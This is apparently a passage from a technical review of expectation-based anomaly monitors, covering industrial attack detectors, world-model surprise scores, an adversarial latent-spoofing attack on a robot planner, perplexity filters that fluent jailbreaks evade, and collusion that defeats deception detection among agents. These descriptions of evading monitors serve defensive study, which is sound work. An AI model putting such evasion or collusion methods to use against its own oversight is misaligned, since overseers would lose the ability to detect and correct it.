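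The base rate of deliberate attacks is uncertain, because an attacker can do nothing for a year and then falsify every reading for an hour. Almost every alarm during that hour is real, though a single isolated alarm is still most likely false. Because real alarms cluster in this way, the monitor can benefit from combining evidence over time, as the cumulative sum does.

### Eleven detectors with the same false-alarm limit

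A fair comparison of detectors gives each one the same false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors this way on two processes. These are the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 53 channels, and a real test facility that circulates hot liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Both give a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a detector that scores every reading would raise about three false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1% and about 29 at 1%. Blakely chose to report results at a fixed rate before seeing any of them.

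Blakely took recordings of normal operation and altered them in nine ways, each representing a type of attack. Seven of these also worked on the simulator, which lacked the equipment for the other two. Blakely scaled each change to the channel's normal range, which allowed the same attack design to run on both processes. The main results use the second of four severity levels, where values often move far from normal but stay within the limits of an ordinary high or low alarm.

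The classical detectors were principal component analysis (PCA), Hotelling's T² (a close relative of the chi-square score), an isolation forest and a change-point detector. The neural ones were an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster. The other five looked for broken statistical dependencies or causal links between channels. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector in each of the first two groups flagged:

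| Attack | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Values pinned outside the normal range | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Small changes resembling an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related channels moved consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
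| Sensor precision degraded | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the plant than on the simulator. The best classical detector still caught seven of the nine attacks completely, but it flagged only 6% of the altered readings in the flow attack, down from all of them on the simulator. The remaining detectors missed the replay attack too. Replayed readings are genuine, and a plant that runs steadily produces much the same readings now as it did an hour ago.

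The detectors' ranking on the simulator only partly matched their ranking on the plant. At the 0.1% limit, about 22% of pairs of detectors were in the opposite order. A simulator can therefore give some idea of which detector to try, but its detection rates can't be used to estimate performance on a real plant.

The classical column shows the best of four detectors for each attack, so its scores don't show that one detector is enough. The change-point detector measures how quickly a channel changes. It did no better than chance when an attack shifted related channels by a constant amount, and worse than chance when an attack pinned a sensor at a fixed value, because the pinned sensor's readings changed less than a healthy one's. PCA, which compares levels, separated the pinned readings from normal ones perfectly.

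These results do not show that neural forecasters are generally worse. Blakely set each neural network's options once without tuning them, and taking the best of four gives an advantage over taking the best of two. The test periods and the thresholds both came from the training data. About 96% of the plant's labelled segments were in steady operation, and Blakely expects neural models to do better when a plant is starting up or changing modes. None of the attacks was adaptive, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

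### How scoring conventions inflated published results

Blakely's rates count individual readings, which can make a detector look less useful than it is. Suppose an attack lasts an hour, or 120 readings. A detector that flags 12% of them still raises about 14 alarms, and an operator may need only one. This reasonable idea underlies point adjustment, a common scoring convention for time series in which every reading in an attack counts as detected if the detector flags any of them.

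In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises recall from 20% to 79% and F1 from 32% to 85% for the same detector alarms.

Point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if any one of them is flagged, can make random guessing look excellent. Suppose a recording has one reading per second, and attacks lasting ten minutes each make up a tenth of the data. A program that flags 1% of all readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one of the 600 readings in each attack. After point adjustment, its recall is 99.8%, its precision is about 92% and its F1 is about 96%. Without the adjustment, its F1 is below 2%.

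The same thing happens with real data. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that random scores reached an F1 of 96.9% on SWaT with point adjustment and 21.6% without. The adjusted score is higher than those of all seven published methods in the comparison and every F1 in the previous section's table of SWaT results. A high F1 on SWaT therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was point-adjusted. The paper proposes a stricter version of point adjustment that gives full credit for an attack only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it.

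Point adjustment also hides delay. A detector that raises its first alarm in the last minute of an hour-long attack gets the same credit as one that raises it in the first minute. Most other measures also handle delay poorly, according to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025). *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and lists other causes of misleading scores, including thresholds tuned to improve the result and benchmark labels that mark ordinary-looking readings as anomalies.

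Newer measures fix much of the problem, at least when researchers report a single run. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) compared random scores with six real detectors on 250 recordings. Under the newer measures, one random run came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of recordings. Lyu then reported only the best of several random runs, as happens when researchers try many random seeds and publish only the best result. With affiliation F1, a measure that gives credit for near misses, the best of three runs came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Measures based on the ROC curve, which compares detection rates with false-alarm rates, reached 60% to 64%. Most measures based on precision and recall stayed at or below 10%, because random alarms have very low precision when anomalies are rare. These precision-recall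 measures did less well on one of the five other benchmarks. Lyu did not test SWaT, but the advice to state the number of runs applies there too.

The most useful figures for an operator are how many separate attacks the monitor caught, how long it took to catch each one, and how many false alarms it raised per day.

### What happens after an alarm

After an alarm, the system can block the suspicious input, fall back on another source, ask a person, or have the main detector abstain. The tank's filter can do the first two together by rejecting the reading and continuing from its own forecast. The standard deviation of the forecast level then rises from the usual 1.4 cm to 3.6 cm an hour after the last accepted reading, and to 17 cm after a day. That is good enough to keep the water between 1 and 3 metres for some time, provided the flow meter readings can be trusted.

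Automatic corrections are riskier. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes factories that respond to a cumulative-sum alarm by estimating how far the process has shifted and adjusting it to compensate. This works if the process has shifted, but if only the reading is false, the adjustment pushes a healthy process off target, which may be what the attacker wants. Factories without automatic correction usually stop the process until someone has fixed it. Starting the cumulative sum at h/2 after the restart helps catch a failed repair. It cuts the average time to detect a bias of 1 from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but honest data then cause a false alarm every 430 readings instead of every 465.

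Overruling the main detector at every alarm can do more harm than the attacks. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple mathematical model of a detector that is right 93% of the time. A second detector flags the inputs that the first is likely to get wrong. Reversing the first detector's decision at every flag lowers accuracy to 79%, because about three in four of the flagged decisions were right. During a sustained attack that makes half of all inputs misleading, the original detector does no better than chance, and reversing some decisions helps. Echauz and colleagues therefore recommend responding to campaigns instead of single inputs. Their model has only one input variable, and reversing a decision is more drastic than abstaining, but the benefits of any response still have to outweigh the harm it does on false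 alarms.

Asking a person avoids many of these mistakes if the person has time to investigate, but an attacker can use up that time with false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an electronic alarm during a building's normal operation, when the staff are more used to false alarms. An attacker who can falsify readings doesn't have to wait for such a period, because any wildly implausible value will set off the monitor.

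Suppose a control room can investigate ten alarms a day, and honest data cause three. An attacker provokes 27 more, then launches the real attack, which causes one. If the staff choose ten of the 31 at random, they have only about a one in three chance of investigating the real attack. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it limits false alarms only for honest inputs, and the attacker's inputs are manipulated. The attack can succeed even if the monitor makes no errors, so it is closer to what Courand called defeating a system than to deceiving it.

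Each obvious response has a drawback. Raising the threshold lets the real attack distort readings further before it triggers an alarm. Blocking every flagged reading lets the attacker decide which sensors the plant loses. Staff can treat a burst of alarms from one sensor as a single incident, which saves time but can hide a second attack among those alarms. The attacker also takes a risk, because a burst of absurd readings is a sign of tampering unless staff mistake it for a broken sensor.

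## Predicting scenes and text

The tank reports one number every five minutes, but a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, few of which matter for safety. A forecaster that predicted every pixel of a street would often get its largest residuals from leaves and shadows. Expectation models for cameras therefore usually predict something more abstract, such as a list of objects or a compressed code for the whole scene.

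### A world model that predicts its sensors

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes an architecture for self-driving cars that depends on a world model, a continually updated description of the road, the vehicles and pedestrians on it, and where each of them is likely to go. Perception software normally starts with the sensor data. A neural network turns each camera frame into a list of objects, and other software merges these lists into a description of the scene. In the proposed architecture, the world model predicts what each sensor's software should report next, and that software sends back the prediction error. The paper uses the name "predictive processing" for this approach, after a similar theory of human perception in neuroscience.

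Small errors adjust the world model, much as small residuals adjust a Kalman filter's estimate. Large errors count as surprise and go to a second level, which is slower but can apply general knowledge. Suppose a van on the freeway has a bicycle painted on its rear. The object detector labels it a van from far away but a bicycle at closer range. The world model predicted a van, so the error is large. The second level can use the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on the freeway to keep the label "van".

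The right response depends on which sensors disagree with the model. If only one does, the system can ignore it for a few frames. If low sun dazzles all the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck. If many different sensors disagree at once, the world has probably changed, so the system revises its model. This last rule works well for faults, because unrelated sensors rarely fail together. But an attacker who can make the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) all report the same false scene will get it into the world model.

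The second level is also meant to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, this level can add a "ghost" to the model, a vehicle that might be behind the truck, and give it a low probability. A vehicle that then appears would cause little surprise, whether real or forged, although the car using the model would already be driving more cautiously because of the ghost.

Many monitors instead check whether an input resembles the training data, for example by measuring an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent but don't think they contribute much to assurance. A classifier fits a curve to its training examples, and an image it labels correctly may be only a few pixel changes away from several it gets wrong. Such changes can often defeat the similarity check as well. The world model, by contrast, tests whether the reported object fits what was there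 a moment ago.

Jha and colleagues also want the monitor to use much the same sensors and software as the main system. They argue that a cruder monitor would raise too many false alarms, and that a second machine-learning system would probably get less development and testing than the first. But sharing sensors and software gives up some of the independence that makes an expectation model useful. They give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. Its sensors report no red cars, so its world model contains none and predicts none, and the prediction error stays at zero until the collision. They propose to look for such blind spots by simulating a few million miles of driving and comparing the world model with the simulated world. That could find a blindness to red cars, but random driving is unlikely to find a blind spot that an attacker has tied to a rare pattern.

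The paper is, in its own words, "purely conceptual", with no mathematics or case study. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), in slides also titled *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, still listed experimental validation as needed, though they noted that Jha's group now had some. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, are more cautious about the timescale. They recommend the architecture but treat assured perception as a longer-term challenge, and for the near term they prefer several layers of simpler guards, such as automatic emergency braking.

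### What Jha's group tested

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-layer monitor built on the same principles. The first layer checks the classifier's internal features. The second computes how likely an object's label is, given all the other objects in the picture. An elephant in a living room should get a low probability even if the elephant looks normal.

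To test the second layer, Roy and colleagues made 106,060 pictures with an object in a surprising place. They measured the AUC, the chance that a score ranks an out-of-place object as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their monitor reached 0.98, a version without context labels reached 0.59, and the classifier's own confidence reached only 0.043. Reversing the confidence score would raise its AUC to about 0.96, so the comparison doesn't show that confidence carries no information. Either the classifier was more confident about misplaced objects or someone reversed a sign.

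Context also made the network worse at labeling misplaced objects. With context, its accuracy rose from 77% to 98% on ordinary objects but fell from 69% to 30% on misplaced ones. A network that has learned that elephants don't belong in living rooms will tend to mislabel an elephant in one. This is a good reason to use the expectation to flag a mismatch rather than to overwrite the label. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) does this by predicting each label with and without context and flagging those that differ.

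Jha reports in *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI* that context helped a classifier recognise partly covered objects in street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. Covering half of each object cut an ordinary image classifier's accuracy from 88.7% to 79.2%, but the accuracy of a classifier that also used context fell only from 95.5% to 93.1%. Bicycles, about 1% of the objects, were much harder to recognise. When they were half covered, the ordinary classifier recognised 2% of them and the contextual classifier 31%.

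These tests use strange or incomplete scenes, in which nobody positioned the objects to evade the monitor. A deceiver would rather add a false object that fits the scene, such as a car on a road, than one that doesn't, such as an elephant in a living room.

### Surprise inside a learned world model

The world model that Jha and colleagues propose describes objects a person could name. Most learned world models instead use a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to use for predicting what happens next. An encoder computes the latent state from the camera image, and a predictor forecasts the next state from the current one and the robot's action.

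If the model produces probabilities, it makes one forecast of the next state before the new image arrives and a revised estimate afterwards. Bayesian surprise measures how far the new image moved the estimate:

surprise = KL( q(zₜ | past, new image) ‖ p(zₜ | past) )

Here zₜ is the latent state, p is the forecast, q is the revised estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If p and q were normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the surprise would be d²/(2σ²), which has the same form as half the Kalman filter's score for one sensor.

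*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) applies this score to a model of the DreamerV3 type, which learns behaviour from imagined experience. Surprise grew in proportion to the noise the researchers added to the input. An agent with several sensors could therefore reject the ones that caused the most surprise and continue with the rest.

Such a score can only register differences that the encoder keeps. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for safety. If the encoder gives both the same latent state, a switch from one to the other causes no surprise. The encoder can also keep irrelevant detail. In one robot-arm task, researchers redrew a scene with the arm in the same position but the checkerboard floor slightly shifted. The squared distance between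 the two latent states was 223, compared with 193 when the arm moved by 23 degrees. A monitor based on such distances could therefore react more strongly to the floor shift than to the arm movement.

### The attack on LeWorldModel

The floor comparison comes from *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a surprise monitor against deliberate attacks. The target, LeWorldModel, encodes each image as 192 numbers. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, simulates many sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal's. Its surprise score is the squared distance between the state it predicted for the next frame and the state it computes when that frame arrives.

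In the main task, Push-T, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The attacker knows the encoder's weights and alters an image so that the encoder produces nearly the same latent state as it would if the block were somewhere else. Each colour value changes by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would not notice. Bhosikar and colleagues checked the result with a separate network that reads positions from latent states and played no part in the attack. When the false position was 17 pixels from the true one, this network placed the block nearer to the false position in 73% of scenes, and in 98% when colour values could change by up to 8.

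Altering only the goal image cut planning success on Push-T from 87% to 32%. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for this attack on all four tasks. The column "openly false goal" gives the results when the planner received an ordinary picture of the wrong goal.

| Task | Clean goal | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 | Openly false goal | Random noise up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
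| Push-T | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 87.7 |
| Two-Room | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 |
| Reacher | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 60.4 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 70.8 |

Performance fell least on the Cube task, mainly because the cube was already within the goal area at the start of 73% of episodes. On Push-T, the planner usually pursued the attacker's goal competently. With changes of up to 8, the block ended closer to the false target than to the real one in 65% of episodes. Altering the live camera images instead of the goal was about as harmful, cutting success to 35% with changes of up to 4.

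Random noise of up to 8 did no harm. It moved the latent state by at most 0.42, while producing a false block position required moving it by 7 to 18. Good performance on noise is therefore little evidence that a monitor can handle this attack.

Bhosikar and colleagues then measured surprise on 498 short clips. When they altered a single frame in an otherwise clean clip, so that the block appeared to jump 17 pixels and back, the prediction error rose by a factor of 23 to 132, and the monitor flagged all 498 clips. When they altered every frame so that the false block moved consistently, the error rose only by a factor of 2.8 to 5.6, and the monitor flagged 42% to 59% of clips. Every forecast then starts partly from the false position, so each new frame matches the forecast fairly well. The tank's filter had the same weakness when a sensor read a constant 3 cm too low.

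Even the 59% detection rate is optimistic, because the alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of honest clips. At the 0.1% rate that Blakely used for plant detectors, the monitor would probably have caught fewer attacks and could not have caught more. The attack also only matched each altered image to the false scene, while an adaptive attacker could try to keep surprise low as well.

The altered goal image produced no prediction error because the model never predicts the goal image, so raising the monitor's sensitivity wouldn't help. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera frame, but they did not test this or any other new defence. Checks on the model itself did not help either, since the attacker never changes its weights. One statistic from training, which measures whether the latent states follow a bell-shaped distribution, flagged 49% to 100%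 of clean batches with little movement.

The attacker in these experiments had the encoder's weights and could change the digital image directly. Bhosikar and colleagues did not try the attack through a physical camera or on a model they could not inspect. LeWorldModel's weights are public, though, so anyone attacking a robot that uses them unmodified can easily get them.

### Prediction error as a reason for caution

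When a world model's predictions are unreliable, a monitor can make the robot more cautious instead of stopping it. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the prediction error to decide how cautious a robot should be. The robot has a safety filter, which replaces a planned action with a safer one if the predicted next state looks too dangerous. A learned function V gives each latent state a safety value. If the world model predicts states that are safer than the real ones, V is too high and the filter acts late.

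At every step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one it infers from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, searches for the most dangerous state within that radius, and evaluates the action by that state's value. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

The radius comes from an adaptive version of conformal calibration. The filter sets it at the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors and updates αₜ after each observation:

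αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set the target α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05, so an error outside the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04 and widens the next radius, while an error inside raises αₜ by 0.01. Over a long run, about 20% of errors fall outside, even if the data change over time. A cap on the radius stops the search from reaching meaningless states. The guarantee for the capped radius assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, an assumption that may fail when the filter changes the robot's behaviour.

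In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A rival filter compared the predictions of several models and became cautious only if they disagreed. The predictions agreed but were all wrong, so the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the rise in prediction error and steered the car away from the obstacle.

They also tested a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs with recorded movements. When the images arrived late, their filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best of three alternatives. But it needed more computing time (40 milliseconds per step against 17 or 18), and in a simulated task the arm more often stayed safe without finishing the job.

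None of these errors was deliberate, but the design also affects how the robot responds to attacks. An alarm threshold that adapts to recent errors becomes more tolerant during a sustained attack, whereas here larger errors make the robot more cautious. An attacker could still bring the robot to a standstill by causing large errors, or leave the filter as permissive as before by keeping them small. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the second danger a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

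### Perplexity filters for text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The same predictions can show whether a prompt looks like ordinary writing. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave token i after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise score, −ln p, over all N tokens.

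Suppose each word is one token and a model assigns the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1 to the words in "the dog barked loudly". Their product is 0.0001, whose fourth root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. For "loudly the barked dog", the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.001, which gives a perplexity of 1,000.

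In 2023 researchers developed attacks in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The search rewarded compliance, not readability, so the strings usually looked like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that these strings had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2, a small, older language model. A threshold on perplexity alone also flagged too many ordinary prompts, so they trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which caught most of the attacks in their test.

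Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a long stretch of ordinary text can mask a short unusual one. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. A filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of text separately, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm on a product code or a line in an unusual language.

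More recent attacks often use fluent language, such as an invented story or a false justification. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of such attacks, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five threshold settings. The records included 346 successful jailbreaks, in which the prompt got the model to ignore its safety rules. The paper describes this as a failure of deployment, because the filter's designers had warned that it would miss prompts written by people.

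Fluent malicious text passes a perplexity filter because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not what the writer wants. "I am a nurse and need to check a dose" is equally predictable whether or not a nurse wrote it. Fluent attacks can have lower perplexity than honest prompts, which contain typos, names and code fragments. In that case, lowering the threshold would flag many honest users before the attackers.

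### When unfamiliar data gets a high probability

Fluent attacks use ordinary text for an unusual purpose. Generative models can also give a high probability to data that looks nothing like their training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. A monitor that flagged low likelihoods would have passed the house numbers and flagged the familiar pictures first.

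Part of the explanation is that the most likely single point can be very atypical. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If that many numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum of squares follows a chi-square distribution, as the Kalman filter's score does, with mean 3,072 and standard deviation 78. A list of 3,072 zeros has the highest density, but its sum of squares is 39 standard deviations below the mean, so a genuine sample will almost certainly not look like it. The equivalent photograph would be something like a plain grey square.

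Smoothness has a similar effect. In an image with little detail, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the image gets a high likelihood whatever it depicts. Images of house numbers tend to be smoother than photographs of animals.

Normalizing flows have a further difficulty. They turn an image x into a code z of the same length by a reversible function g, and compute

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂g/∂x)|

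The last term measures how much g stretches or shrinks the space around x. A point can therefore get a high density because of this stretching, even if its code is unremarkable. Jha adds that a reversible function cannot change the basic shape of a distribution. If the codes form one connected cloud and the real data form two separate clusters, the flow has to leave some probability in the gap between the clusters.

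One of several proposed corrections subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model, which captures general properties such as smoothness but not the content of the training set. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores −10,000 under the main model and −10,400 under the background model, while a photograph of a house number scores −7,000 and −6,950. The house number has the higher raw score, but after subtraction the dog scores +400 and the house number −50. A related method estimates an image's complexity from the size of its compressed file. Both methods depend on how well the background model or the compressor captures the irrelevant detail.

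Another correction is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. This catches the list of zeros. It is less reliable for single images whose likelihoods overlap with those of normal images, and an attacker can evade it fairly easily, since very different images can have the same likelihood.

A third option is to model the features a trained classifier extracts, so that smoothness and other pixel-level details have less influence. Roy and colleagues' first layer does this. On the same pair of datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it rejected 84% of the house numbers, compared with 45% for a monitor that used only the classifier's confidence.

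## Predicting the main model's outputs

A likelihood score depends only on the input, so it misses manipulated inputs that look ordinary. An expectation model can instead predict the main detector's answer, using other experts, a second classifier, a cleaned copy of the input or a physical law. How hard it is to evade such a model depends mainly on whether the attacker can also influence its prediction.

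### Predicting one expert from the others

Decision makers often combine advice from several sources, such as diagnostic programs and human specialists, and usually assume that every source is honest. Santos and Johnson (2004), in *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems*, proposed checking each source with collaborative filtering, which online shops use to predict what a customer will like from the ratings of similar customers. Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, used the correlations between agents (people or programs) to predict how each one would reason.

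Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, make the prediction with GroupLens, an algorithm originally designed to recommend news articles. It starts from the agent's own average answer and adjusts it according to how far the other agents currently are from their averages:

predicted answer = ā + Σ r_b (x_b − x̄_b) / Σ |r_b|

Here ā is the average past answer of the agent being examined, x_b is agent b's current answer, x̄_b is b's average, and r_b is the correlation between the two agents' past answers. An agent who usually disagrees with the examined agent is also useful, because r_b is then negative.

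Suppose analyst A rates the danger of events from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. Three other analysts rate a new event:

| Analyst | Average rating | Correlation with A | Rating of the new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 0.9 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | −0.5 | 3 |

The formula predicts that A will output about 7.5. If A outputs 3, the residual is −4.5. Past prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, so this residual is well beyond Li and Santos's alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations.

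Li and Santos tested the method on a court case from a Hong Kong television drama in which the plaintiff's accusation is false. They represented the plaintiff's beliefs with a Bayesian network, which links claims by conditional probabilities. To simulate the lie, they added the conclusion the plaintiff wanted as if it were evidence and used the network to compute which other claims would fit it. They also made 29 honest agents, 19 by slightly changing the plaintiff's network and 10 by changing a true victim's network. The lie changed nine claims, and the method flagged eight of them. The ninth scored 2.93, just below the threshold, while the three other claims the method could check scored less than 0.5.

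A large residual could also come from an honest change of mind, so Li and Santos compare the story with those of honest agents who reached the same conclusion. Someone who has changed their mind should differ from their own past but still resemble these agents. A liar tends to miss details. The plaintiff said that the defendant had supplied drugs from a club but did not change the detail that he was new there, whereas in a true victim's story he would have been a regular. The claims that deviated most from the plaintiff's own beliefs tended to be the most convincing, deviating least from the honest agents' stories (a correlation of −0.52). In stories with random errors instead of deliberate ones, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.98.

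These results are partly due to the test's design. Li and Santos programmed the simulated liar to reason backwards from a conclusion. Most of the honest agents are near copies of the liar's honest self, so its honest answer is easier to predict than a real witness's would be.

Collusion is a more basic problem. Suppose B joins A's deception and rates the new event 2 instead of 8. The prediction for A falls from 7.5 to 4.8, so A's rating of 3 no longer raises an alarm. The honest analyst C may now look like the liar. If C's correlations are 0.6 with A, 0.6 with B and −0.5 with D, the formula predicts a rating of 2.8 for C. C's honest rating of 6 is 3.2 points higher, enough to raise an alarm if C's past errors also have a standard deviation of 1.

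Santos and Li ran preliminary experiments on identifying more than one deceiver, but the 2012 test had only one. Deceivers who act separately should be easier to find than a group that coordinates its answers, because the errors of separate deceivers won't support each other. Colluding agents can also create a false belief by combining only true statements. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), agents that did this succeeded in up to 74.4% of attempts against proprietary language models and 70.6% against open-weight ones.

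### Hiding what half of the features are for

Analyst B could distort the prediction because it was based partly on B's answers. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) presents Predict-Detect, a design that compares the main classifier's outputs with those of a second classifier, which attackers never see.

The design is for services that label a stream of inputs as legitimate or malicious. An attacker submits trial inputs, sees which ones the service accepts, and then sends many similar ones. Sethi and Kantardzic call the resulting change in the data adversarial drift. Unlike ordinary drift, it affects only the malicious inputs, and its direction depends on the classifier the attacker wants to evade.

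Suppose legitimate inputs have the two features (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, the attacker eventually learns to send (1, 1), and nothing then distinguishes the attack from legitimate data. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it is easier to fool because it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1). But the attacker can't learn by trial and error that the second feature matters, so many attacks will send (1, 0), which is easier to notice because it differs from legitimate inputs.

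Predict-Detect works as follows:

1. The designers rank the features by how well each separates the two classes and deal them out alternately into two groups.
2. They train a visible classifier on one group and a hidden classifier on the other. Both receive complete inputs, but during training each sees a fixed default value in place of the other group's features.
3. For every input, the service returns only the visible classifier's answer. It records dₜ = 1 if the two classifiers disagree and dₜ = 0 if they agree.
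4. It updates a running disagreement rate, Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ, where λ = (N − 1)/N and N is usually 500 or 1,000.
5. If the rate moves more than 3 standard deviations from its normal value, a person labels the next N inputs.
6. If accuracy on those inputs has also dropped by more than 3 standard deviations, the system retrains both classifiers on them.

The designers estimate normal disagreement and accuracy from the original training data by training on nine tenths of it, measuring both on the rest, and repeating this ten times. Suppose the classifiers normally disagree on 4% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 1%, and an attack raises disagreement on new inputs to 34%. With N = 500, the running rate passes the 7% threshold after about 53 inputs.

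Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. One was artificial. The others contained mouse movements of humans and bots, features of phishing and genuine websites, and handwritten zeros and eights. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker mixed in trial inputs from input 1,000 and began the main attack at input 10,000, using only examples that it was confident would pass. This last step defeats monitors such as MD3, an earlier method by the same researchers that counts how many inputs the classifier is unsure about. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, including the honest first half:

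| Dataset | No updates | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Predict-Detect caught all four attacks, while MD3 caught none. Predict-Detect needed labels for only 2.5% of inputs, compared with 100% for the method in the last column. In longer streams with five attacks each, it caught every attack and needed labels for 5% to 7% of inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic summarise the share of inputs needing labels as under 6% on average.

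That figure depends mostly on how often attacks occur. Each alarm in the longer streams required 1,000 labels, or 1% of the 100,000 inputs, so five real alarms required 5%. The 7% case also had two false alarms. A service with rarer attacks would need fewer labels, unless it had correspondingly more false alarms.

The table shows a version that regroups the features after every attack. With this version, an attacker could learn over several rounds what all the features are for. Another version keeps the original groups, so the hidden features stay hidden, but its accuracy averaged about 2 percentage points lower over the five attacks.

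Hiding features also reduces accuracy before any attack. In a separate test on five security datasets, the worse of two classifiers trained on half the features was between 0.1 and 4.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all of them, with the largest loss on phishing. Hiding only 10% of the features caused one extra alarm on phishing and two on digits. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

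Real attacks usually make up much less than half of the traffic. To test this imbalance on the artificial data, Sethi and Kantardzic made only 5% of inputs malicious, lowered the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations and allowed 25 labels per alarm. They used up to half of those labels on inputs where the classifiers disagreed. About 48% of the labelled inputs were then malicious, compared with 4% when they chose at random, and the F1 score over the stream was 0.84 instead of 0.66.

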